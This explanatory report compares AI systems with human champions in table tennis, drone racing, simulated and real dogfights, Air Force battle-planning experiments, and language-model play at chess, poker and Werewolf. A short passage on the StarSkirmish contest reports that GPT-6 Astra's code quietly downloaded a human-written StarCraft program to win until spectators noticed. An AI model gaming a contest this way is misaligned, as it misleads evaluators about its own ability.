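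Spranger's reply covers how Ace moves but not how it sees. Ace views the ball from several sides at once and measures its spin directly, while a player has to judge spin by eye. Ace also reacts about ten times faster than a player. A victory with these advantages doesn't show that a robot with human eyesight and reactions could compete with professionals.

The cameras don't explain the whole result, however. Sony says that much of the vision system stayed the same after April 2025, when Ace lost to both professionals. The team cut the time needed to detect the ball by only about 1.5 milliseconds. It made larger changes elsewhere:

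- The control network roughly doubled in size, to about 4.5 million weights, and trained on shots from the earlier matches.
- A new reward encouraged Ace to anticipate the ball and move early to the place where it would hit it.
- The developers removed more than 4 kilograms from the robot and fitted stronger motors to two joints.

Good cameras may be necessary for Ace to play at this level, but better control and hardware probably account for most of its improvement. Letting Ace play with two cameras mounted on the robot itself would test this directly, but Sony does not appear to have published such a test.

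Humanoid robots are much further behind. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, the robots competing in table tennis had no cameras of their own and relied on ten around the table, according to *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (Global Times, 2026). Another humanoid exchanged fast rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning in an exhibition at the opening ceremony, but in the competition robots played only other robots. *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final 2–0.

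### How a racing drone sees and steers

In drone racing, a pilot wears a headset showing live video from the drone's camera and steers by remote control. Autonomous drones were slow at first. Top speeds in one series of competitions rose from 0.6 metres a second in 2016 to 2.5 in 2019. In a 2019 contest with more prize money, the two best teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot.

The drones that later beat champions find their way around the track in four steps:

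1. A neural network finds the gates in the camera image.
2. Software compares their apparent size, shape and position with a map of the track, and calculates where the drone must be.
3. A motion sensor measures the drone's acceleration and rotation between images. The software combines this with the position calculated from the gates, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time.
4. A second network turns the estimated position, speed and orientation into commands. Swift's network sets the total thrust and how fast the drone rotates, which are the same things a human pilot controls. TU Delft's network sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. It has only three layers of 64 artificial neurons, so it can run on the drone's small flight computer.

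A crash can disrupt this process even if the drone still flies. The camera on TU Delft's drone sat in a flexible mount that shifted on impact, so the software misjudged the direction of every gate. After a crash or repair, the team flew the track with one of its safer networks, then adjusted the assumed camera angle until the predicted gate outlines matched those in the recorded images.

### Swift

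Kaufmann and colleagues raced Swift against three champions on a 75-metre track with seven gates. Each pilot had a week to practise, and each race lasted three laps. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also recorded the fastest race time, half a second faster than Vanover's best.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against the champions. This is weak evidence that it was more likely to win than they were, because an equally matched racer would win at least 15 about 21% of the time. There is stronger evidence that Swift was faster, because it was slower than the human in only two of its ten losses. It hit a gate in four of the others and collided with the opponent in the remaining four.

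Swift had some advantages over the pilots. It could measure its own acceleration, and it responded in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. It left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average. But its camera took only 30 pictures a second, compared with 120 for the pilots' cameras. Swift flew tighter turns, perhaps because its training rewarded long-term progress, while people tend to plan only as far as the next gate.

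The researchers had also been able to equip their own hall with motion capture and collect training data there. *On Your Own* (2025) suggests how much such access can help. Its drone outperformed professional pilots in a hall with measuring equipment, but was only "competitive" with a champion in a hall without it.

### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) removed most of this home advantage. The organisers supplied the drones and chose the hall and track. They allowed each drone one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and banned external positioning systems and precise measurement of the track. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the same contest and gives the track length as 170 metres.

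TU Delft's drone won the main event, a two-lap time trial through 11 gates, with a best time of 16.56 seconds. It then entered a knockout tournament against human pilots and other autonomous drones, and beat three human champions in a row. This was the first time an autonomous drone had won an independently organised tournament of this kind.

The drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59. The organisers recorded no finishing time for either of its human opponents. In the final they recorded no time for either side, although Robin Ferede of the TU Delft team told ESA that the drone crossed the line first. The human pilots' times in the other heats ranged from 19.1 to 24.1 seconds, so the drone was probably faster than them on that track. But each round was a single heat, and an equally matched racer would win three in a row one time in eight. Two other teams'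 drones failed to finish their quarter-finals against human pilots and were eliminated.

TU Delft had trained several networks with different balances of speed and safety, and the team switched and adjusted them between runs. Its fastest network took about 16 seconds. Its most reliable took about 23 seconds and completed 38 of 43 flights, and hardware or development work caused most of the failures. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, TU Delft came third because its drone had no way of avoiding collisions.

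### Minchan Kim's final

The second A2RL championship took place in Abu Dhabi in January 2026 with the same sensor restrictions. TII Racing, a team from the emirate's Technology Innovation Institute, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds, 0.8 seconds ahead of TU Delft, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*. TII Racing's drone then raced world champion Minchan Kim of South Korea in a best-of-nine final, which Kim won 5–4.

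According to TII's own account, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), Kim often let the drone take the lead in the early heats while he flew controlled lines and waited for it to crash. The lead changed several times and the score reached 4–4. Kim pushed harder from the start of the ninth heat, and the drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

The fastest lap did not decide the final because a crash matters less in a time trial than in a heat. In the 2025 time trial, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest time counted, so it could crash on most attempts and still win. A drone that crashes in a heat usually loses that heat. Suppose a drone wins whenever it finishes, its opponent always finishes, and each heat has 22 gates, as two laps did in 2025. If the drone clears each gate 99% of the time, it finishes about 80% of heats. If it clears each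 gate 97% of the time, it finishes only 51%, and the match is almost even although the drone is faster.

A person racing such a drone does better to fly safely than to chase it. Human pilots also slow down when they have a clear lead. Swift could not adjust its flying in these ways, since it had no information about its opponent and flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it could therefore take too much risk when leading and too little when trailing.

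Human pilots can also recover from some crashes. If the drone still flies, the pilot can work out from the camera view where he is and carry on. Swift was not trained to do this. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on TII's team, told Dajani that Kim had fallen during the final and recovered, which her team's drone could not do. She added that unfamiliar lighting could affect the drone's camera, and that turbulence from another drone could disrupt its sensors and make it lose control. Kim also complained of turbulence from the drone in front of him, but he could drop back to avoid it.

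A 5–4 score is almost no evidence of which competitor was better, and a few more reliable flights would have reversed it. Kim may also have known more than most pilots about how autonomous drones fly, since *On Your Own* thanks him and two other pilots for their advice. As of early October 2026, no leading pilot appears to have raced an autonomous drone since then.

Autonomous drones had more trouble when several raced at once. In a four-drone race on the day of the final, two hit gates almost immediately and a third flew off course, leaving one to complete the track. TU Delft won the main multi-drone event, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones*, a year after finishing third because its drones lacked collision avoidance.

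## Air combat and battle planning

In a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, each pilot tries to get behind the other, whereas racing drones follow a marked course and mostly ignore one another. In 2020 a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. AI systems have since flown real fighters against crewed ones, but nobody has published a score. The US Air Force has released more figures about battle planning, and claims that software outperformed military staff at it.

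### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the AlphaDogfight Trials between October 2019 and August 2020. Eight companies entered programs that flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from the Maryland contractor Heron Systems, then faced a pilot with the call sign "Banger". He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently completed the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

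Heron's program won all five fights, each from a different starting situation. In the last one, Banger turned away hard to put distance between the aircraft. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that he survived longer but still didn't land a shot. Five straight wins are unlikely to be luck, so Heron's program was very probably better than Banger at this game.

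The game was much simpler than air combat, and Aviation Week's *DARPA* describes several differences:

- The program always knew the exact position and movement of both aircraft, while Banger had to look for his opponent through a virtual-reality headset.
- The fights were one against one, with no missiles. Even the gun was simplified: an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside an imaginary cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide. Such a cone is about 52 feet across at its far end and 17 feet across at 1,000 feet, so it rewards very precise flying.
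- Banger sat in an ordinary chair and felt none of the forces of a tight turn. This spared him physical strain, although it also removed sensations that pilots are used to. The program had to stay within the forces that a real F-16 can withstand.
- The simulation left out the safety "bubble" that pilots have to keep around each aircraft in training.

The missing bubble mattered because Heron's program turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and swerved at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* notes that pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. If two jets fly towards each other at 500 miles an hour each, they close the last 500 feet in about a third of a second. They close the last 100 feet in 0.07 seconds, which is too little time for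 a person to react.

Banger had therefore trained under rules that discouraged the tactic he faced, and he might have done better with more practice against it. But those rules protect pilots in peacetime and wouldn't bind an enemy. An uncrewed aircraft could also take more risks because it has no pilot who could die in a collision. The tactic depends on knowing exactly where the other aircraft is, however, and the trials did not test whether it works with real sensors. DARPA officials said on the day that AI was still a long way from taking over from pilots in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

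### From the simulator to real fighters

DARPA then moved the work to the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test flight software. In September 2023, AI agents flew it in several dogfights against ordinary F-16s with human pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) described these as the first dogfights between AI and human pilots in real aircraft.

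Officials refused to say who won. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told Defense One (2024) and other reporters that the agents had "performed well", but that asking about a winner did not capture the nuance of the tests. He said the tests were meant to show that the military could safely test AI agents in air combat. The refusal is weak evidence about who won, since a military might want to hide a defeat from the public or a victory from its rivals.

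The X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch off the AI. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights. That is a considerable achievement for software flying a real jet close to another one, but it doesn't show whether the AI won. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that Hefron also said the work was "not primarily about dogfighting". The Air Force wants uncrewed aircraft that can accompany its crewed fighters on missions such as airstrikes and reconnaissance.

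Tests in 2026 addressed one of the main simplifications of AlphaDogfight by making the AI program rely on what its own aircraft could detect. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes how the X-62A used data from an infrared sensor to steer itself into position against a T-38 jet. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights that April, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. But that figure comes from Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, and it doesn't give a success rate because the number of attempts is missing. The T-38 was also only a target and wasn't trying to shoot back.

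In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. A test pilot stays in the cockpit and can take control with a switch (Smith, 2026, *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*). The converted jets will let DARPA test more agents, but the announcement did not mention a contest against a human.

### Fighting beyond visual range

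Fighters can also use radar and missiles to attack aircraft that their pilots cannot see. A pilot who fires too early gives the target time to escape, and one who waits too long may come within range of the enemy's missiles. Neither side knows exactly what the other has detected or intends to do, so this kind of combat involves hidden information, as Stratego does.

In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Centaur, an AI agent from the defence company Helsing, in long-range air combat. Centaur flew a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June, and on the third flight it faced a Gripen D with a human pilot. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft using data from its sensors and signalled to the Gripen E's pilot when to fire simulated missiles, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*.

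Accounts of the flights differ. According to Saab's press release, reprinted in ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), Centaur took control of the aircraft on all three flights. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that the first two runs used a simulator and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third. Either way, Centaur met a crewed aircraft on only one flight, and Saab and Helsing announced no winner. Both companies sell military technology and benefit from favourable publicity. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration commissioned the flights.

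Saab has since flown its own agents on the Gripen E, after training them for millions of simulated flight hours. Its account in Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (November 2026) doesn't identify an opponent or report a result.

### How the Air Force compared people and software

The Air Force has published more about its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that began in 2025. The experiments test software that helps battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Among other tasks, battle managers write courses of action, which are proposals for who should do what, with which weapons and in what order.

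In the second experiment, DASH-2, the task was to choose the best aircraft and weapon to attack each target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched human crews work, then had two weeks to build their tools. Crews using AI then competed against crews without it, as The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* explains. DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, covered broader problems, including relocating aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools in a larger experiment called MASH.

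The table combines figures from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), DVIDS's official account *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

| Experiment | People | Software, or people using it | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | No time given | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
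| DASH-2, 2025 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some machine plans would not have worked |
| DASH-3, 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
| MASH, 2026 | One task in 50–60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time | Analysis unfinished |

The MASH figures are one captain's description of his team's work.

### When the plans failed

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helped lead the experiments, said that the errors in DASH-2 were subtle. For example, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor even though clouds would block its view. The Department of War nevertheless described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". One company's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single correction to its software would have raised that to over 90%.

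Errors like these reduce the advantage of speed, because somebody has to find them. Suppose 70% of a tool's plans are valid and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. Checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the human crew needed to write three. If the officer needs only one workable plan, he can stop at the first that passes, after an average of 1.4 checks, or about three minutes. The tool is then roughly five times faster than the crew, compared with 120 times if checking is ignored. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, and checking them at that rate would leave less than 0.6 seconds for each.

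This example assumes that errors occur independently. A tool that ignores clouds could make the same mistake in every plan on an overcast day, in which case asking it for more plans would not help.

### How much the 97% figure means

DASH-3 produced the Air Force's most striking claim, but its conditions were hard for the human participants. Most had trained for air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them problems that also involved space, cyberspace and the sea. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had an hour to solve the problems, using unfamiliar substitutes for their classified data and networks.

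People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said that people forgot details that the computer retained. He also said that the company behind the best tool had reorganised the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. Some of the tool's advantage therefore came from careful human preparation.

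The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people's overall performance. The Air Force does not appear to have published the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind each percentage. It evaluated the plans itself, in an experiment meant to support its development programme, and has not publicly named the judges or said whether they knew which plans came from software. Scores from independent judges who didn't know the source of each plan would be much stronger evidence.

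The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in DASH-2. The organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the 97% score does not show that the tools had learned to handle clouds.

DASH-3 is still good evidence that software can help staff who face an unfamiliar problem with little time, a common situation in war. It is much weaker evidence that software can help specialists working in their own field. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

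### Valid plans and winning plans

A valid plan uses suitable forces and could achieve its aim, but it may still fail against an enemy who expects it. The Air Force's request for planning tools, published by BidNet Direct, lists questions about speed, accuracy, missed opportunities and the operator's confidence, but none about how well the plans work when an enemy responds.

If a planning tool always recommends the safest valid route for a bomber, an enemy who learns this can move its air defences there. A good planner therefore sometimes has to choose a route that looks worse, just as a poker player sometimes has to bluff. The enemy can also plant false information, so a computer that stores every report has to identify which ones are unreliable.

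Later experiments have become more demanding. While crews were working at a 2026 DASH event, the organisers changed the rules about when forces could attack, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Ohlund said the work had focused on game theory and would continue to. But Henley gives no figures for the quality of the plans, and the host unit wrote the scenarios. Other parts of the US military are also at an early stage. Corbett (2026) writes in *AGAMOTTO* that current command systems lack built-in simulations for exploring alternative plans during an operation.

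No public test has shown a machine winning a campaign against a human command that adapts and deceives. A convincing test would give both sides comparable forces and have them fight repeatedly, so that the human staff could study how the machine fights and change their methods. The DASH experiments tested a much earlier stage, in which people and software proposed plans and the Air Force judged the plans.

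### Autonomy in current wars

Armed forces already use AI in combat, mostly for narrower jobs than running a campaign. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, credited an AI tool with saving many aircraft during Operation Epic Fury. This is a commander's assessment of technology his own service chose to use, not an independent comparison with what people would have done without it.

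In Ukraine, the most familiar example is terminal guidance, which steers a small drone in the last part of its flight. A pilot normally steers by live video, but jamming or terrain can cut the radio link as the drone nears its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target in the video while the link still works. Software then follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers the last 300 metres in 15 seconds, so the software needs to work only briefly.

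Terminal guidance makes jamming less effective, but a person still chooses the target, and the software only steers the drone to it. The software can lose the target behind smoke or follow the wrong object, and if the pilot has marked a decoy, accurate guidance will take the drone to it.

Some developers also offer drones that can search for and select targets without a pilot. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often forces use them this way, because video of a strike rarely shows whether a person or the software chose the target.

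## General-purpose language models at chess, poker and Werewolf

The programs that beat champions at chess, Go, poker and Stratego were all narrow systems. General-purpose language models can attempt any of these games but play them much worse. The best models play chess at about the level of a strong club player and lose steadily to a good poker program.

The broadest comparison comes from Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind built with Kaggle, Google's website for data-science competitions. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for up to 11 models available in February 2026. The models played only one another, so their scores are not win rates against people. They had no access to other software.

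### Chess without a list of legal moves

On each turn, the model receives the current position in a standard text code and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it chooses an illegal move, the only feedback is that the move was illegal, and it gets another try. After three failed retries it loses the game. Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash came first and second, with Elo ratings of 1325 and 1297, too close to show which is stronger. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was fourth at 933, which implies an expected score of about 9% against Gemini 3 Pro. The scale sets the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, at zero, so these ratings can't be compared with human ratings.

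Most games stayed level through the opening, and then the stronger model pulled ahead. The weaker models attempted more illegal moves as games went on. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five retries in a typical game, and often more than ten, while the Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think the models had partly memorised standard openings. A common mistake later in the game was leaving the king in check.

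Small error rates add up over a game. A model that picks a legal move 99% of the time has a 33% chance of attempting at least one illegal move in 40 turns, and at 95% the chance rises to 87%.

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) compares the models' play to human intuition because they consider very few positions, while Stockfish examines millions a second. However, the models sometimes try to move one piece through another, which people who know the rules seldom do. ChessBench (2026), a separate test of language models, attributes illegal moves to models losing track of the board, and reports that play improves sharply when outside software tracks the board for them. In Game Arena, the model receives the current position each turn, so it probably loses track while thinking through possible moves.

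### How the models compare with human chess players

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also matched the models against several levels of Stockfish with known ratings. They describe the resulting rating estimates as approximate, and less reliable for models outside the range of those levels. The Stockfish ratings come from a list for chess programs, so the estimates don't translate directly into human ratings.

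Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, instead tied their estimates to ratings on Lichess, a chess website. Each model played 32 games against eight chess programs of different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an estimated rating of 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster. Under the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 5% of the points against that grandmaster. Even 5% may be too high, because the grandmaster's rating comes from blitz, a fast form of chess, and people play better with more time.

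Newer models do not seem to have closed the gap. Chess Bench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a small independent leaderboard, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first among language models in mid-November 2026. Its rating was 2243 on Lichess's scale for slow games, or roughly 2130 on the international chess federation's scale. GPT-6 Astra was rated at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. Carbon's rating is based on only 13 games and has a 95% interval of 2038 to 2449.

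Such estimates can also vary greatly between tests. Chess Bench LLM rates Gemini 3.1 Pro within 25 points of Bhaskar and colleagues' figure, but rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 1587, almost 500 points below theirs. It also rates GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, slightly above Sol, so chess skill does not closely follow a model's general ability.

Estimates for OpenAI's o3 vary in the same way. It won Kaggle's first chess exhibition in August 2025, beating Grok 4, which repeatedly lost its queen, according to a BBC report reprinted by Hiru News. Kaggle estimated o3's human rating at 1686, the news site Chessdom reports. But *LLM CHESS* (2025), which tested o3 at a low reasoning setting, found only that it was better than the average Chess.com user, whose rating is 611. No other model in the study exceeded that rating.

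No one appears to have published a sizeable series of games between a current language model and rated human players. Chess Bench LLM's developer expects models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting repeated mistakes.

### Poker with mirrored deals

Game Arena's models played two-player no-limit hold'em, starting every hand with 100 big blinds. The usual measure of success is big blinds won per 100 hands, or bb/100. A player who wins 10 bb/100 in a game with a $2 big blind makes $20 every 100 hands.

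To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers shuffled the cards for 100 hands in advance and had each pair of models play them twice, swapping seats and cards. Suppose one model wins 12 big blinds with a pair of aces, and the other wins only 8 with the same aces. The first model comes out 4 big blinds ahead. Some luck remains, because different bets lead to different situations.

Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, and each model played about 180,000 in total. Within a 100-hand session, the models could read the full history and see both players' cards after every hand, even when someone had folded. This gave them far more information about their opponents than a human player normally gets.

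At poker, GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands and was the only model that had an advantage over every opponent. Gemini 3 Pro, which led at chess, lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9.

In a closed group, one model's winnings are another's losses, and GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of all the losses. A positive score may therefore mostly reflect skill at beating the weakest model. xAI's Grok 4 won 27.1 bb/100, the third-best result, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini.

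In two-player poker, both players post a blind every hand, so waiting for good cards is expensive. GPT-5.2, which won the most, raised with 92% of its hands when it acted first. GPT-5 mini raised with a similar 98%, so it probably lost most of its money through later decisions, not through the beginner's mistake of playing too many hands. Gemini 3 Pro was too cautious, raising with only 53% of its hands and folding 44% of the time when its opponent raised first.

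### Against a strong poker program

GTO Wizard, a poker training software company, has tested language models against its own program, which calculates near-equilibrium strategies as it plays. In 2022, that program beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each language model play 5,000 hands against the program. The model started each hand with 200 big blinds and no record of earlier hands.

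| Player | Result against GTO Wizard's program (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 |
| A program that always folds | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |

With blinds of $1 and $2, GPT-5.3 would lose $32 every 100 hands, or $1,600 over the whole test. The top three models are too close to rank with confidence. Grok 4 did about as badly as a program that folds at every opportunity, which fits the idea that its success in Game Arena came from weak opponents. The two tests are not fully comparable, because they used different amounts of money per hand and only Game Arena let models study their opponents.

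The scores include a large correction for luck. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 was ahead by 29.1 bb/100. Provost and colleagues first averaged its result over all the hands their program could have held, given the program's bets, which reduced the gain to 5.5. They then subtracted 9.6 for favourable cards and 13.8 for favourable choices by their program, which picks some of its actions at random, leaving a loss of 17.8. This method needs only about a tenth as many hands as counting chips to reach the same precision.

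It is less clear how GPT-5.3 compares with a professional. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's win rate at around 5 bb/100, but professionals don't normally win at that rate against a near-equilibrium program. Libratus beat four human specialists by 14.7 bb/100 in 2017, close to GPT-5.3's margin of defeat. But Libratus and GTO Wizard's program do not appear to have played each other, so the specialists and GPT-5.3 could have quite different levels of skill despite losing by similar margins.

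A professional could also exploit GPT-5.3's predictable habits. When an opponent raises before the shared cards appear, GPT-5.3 re-raises only with its very best hands, so a person who noticed this could fold to the re-raise and save money. GTO Wizard's program can profit from clear mistakes, but it doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it can't take full advantage of such habits. GPT-5.3 would therefore probably do worse against an observant professional than its score suggests.

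The models also misread their cards, much as they lose track of a chessboard. GPT-5.3 got the suits wrong in about 2% of hands, for example treating a queen of diamonds and a nine of spades as the same suit. GPT-4 once concluded that there were five fives among the shared cards when there were three.

### Werewolf

Werewolf is a game of hidden roles and open discussion. In Game Arena's version, two of the eight players are werewolves, who know each other's identity. The other six are a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers, who don't know anyone else's role. Each round has four steps:

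1. At night, the doctor chooses a player to protect.
2. The seer learns one player's role.
3. The werewolves choose a victim, who leaves the game unless the doctor has protected that player.
4. By day, the survivors discuss what has happened and vote on whom to expel.

The village wins by expelling both werewolves. The werewolves win once they equal the remaining villagers in number.

The organisers first had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight roles to check whether the rules were fair. The village won 73% of games under standard rules, because the seer could reveal his role at once and the doctor could protect him every night. The organisers then stopped the doctor from protecting himself or the same player twice in a row. They also rotated the speaking and voting order, and removed no one when a vote was tied. After these changes, the village won 57% of games.

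Eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf under the revised rules. A model can win because it has good teammates or an easy role, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared how often each model won in each role, giving more weight to the roles that best separated the models. Gemini 3 Pro came first and GPT-5 mini last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did poorly as the seer, who has to share what he knows without arousing suspicion.

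All the players were language models, so the results don't show how well any of them would deceive people or detect human lies. A model may also have won partly by exploiting weaker models' habits, as Grok 4 did at poker.

### Different games, different leaders

The table compares eight of the models across the three games. The Werewolf column uses a simpler Elo calculation that ranks the models in the same order as the main method. The two Elo columns have separate zero points.

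| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (bb/100) | Werewolf (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | 124 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 122 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 96 |

Claude Opus 4.5 would almost never beat Gemini 3 Pro at chess, but it made money at poker while Gemini 3 Pro lost money. A model's skill at one game is therefore a poor guide to its skill at another.

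Google helped build Game Arena, and Google's models lead two of the three games. But the organisers published the code and complete game records. Gemini models were also the strongest at chess among the language models tested by Bhaskar and colleagues and among those tested in Chess Bench LLM.

### When a model can use a game engine

If the rules allowed it, a language model could play the moves recommended by a specialised chess engine such as Stockfish. It would then beat any human, but so would a beginner with the same help. Even a much weaker engine would help. Eubos, which Chess Bench LLM uses to calibrate its ratings, is rated 2357, higher than every language model on the leaderboard. A model could also write its own engine, but the games would then mainly test its programming.

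Engines can also become part of the model. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to one of Leela's neural networks, so that it could use the network's internal analysis of a position. They called the result QUEEN and trained it in several stages:

1. The language model learned to answer questions about a position, such as which pieces could give check.
2. It learned to recommend and explain moves from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had written.
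3. Over seven further rounds, it analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, and another language model combined the analyses into one explanation. The researchers used Stockfish to remove bad examples and trained the model on the rest.

QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 during the last stage, close to the median grandmaster's. An early version without Leela's network lost all 32 of its games. When at least five moves were almost equally good, QUEEN disagreed with Leela's choice 54% of the time, so it was not simply copying Leela. But it needed Leela's knowledge and its own chess training, so its rating is weak evidence of what an ordinary language model can do. Cicero, which reached human-level play at Diplomacy in 2022, also combined a language model with a separate strategic system.

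Whether a test should let models use engines depends on its purpose. A ban makes sense for measuring a model's own ability to plan. But in a contest where nobody can enforce a ban, an opponent has to beat the model together with any software the model can find.

This problem arose in autumn 2026 in StarSkirmish, an online contest in which language models have an hour to write programs that play StarCraft. 24tv.ua's *GPT-6 Astra від OpenAI змусили грати у відеогру*, citing Kotaku, reports that GPT-6 Astra had struggled all day against Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written program. Its code then downloaded and used Stardust, a leading StarCraft program that Bruce Nielsen had written in 2020. Astra's results improved until spectators noticed. The organiser then restored the earlier code and let the model continue.

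## Programming and forecasting contests

Language models play chess and poker far worse than the narrow systems built for those games, but in 2026 one beat the world's best competitive programmers. The same year, AI systems drew roughly level with professional forecasters. In both kinds of contest, competitors work separately, so no opponent can steer a model towards its weaknesses as Go players do with KataGo.

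### Exact answers and good answers

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs online programming contests, holds its World Tour Finals in Tokyo each year. For 2026, it invited 12 finalists to each of two divisions based on their 2025 results.

In the algorithm division, every problem has exact answers that a program must find quickly enough. Judging software accepts or rejects each submission, and contestants earn points for each problem they solve. In the heuristic division, everyone works on one problem that is too large to solve exactly, such as planning deliveries or factory production. Programs are scored on how good their answers are, so contestants can keep improving their programs until time runs out.

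Many heuristic entries use a method called simulated annealing:

1. The program builds a workable plan.
2. It makes a random change and calculates the new score.
3. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, because otherwise it could get stuck with a mediocre plan that no small change improves.
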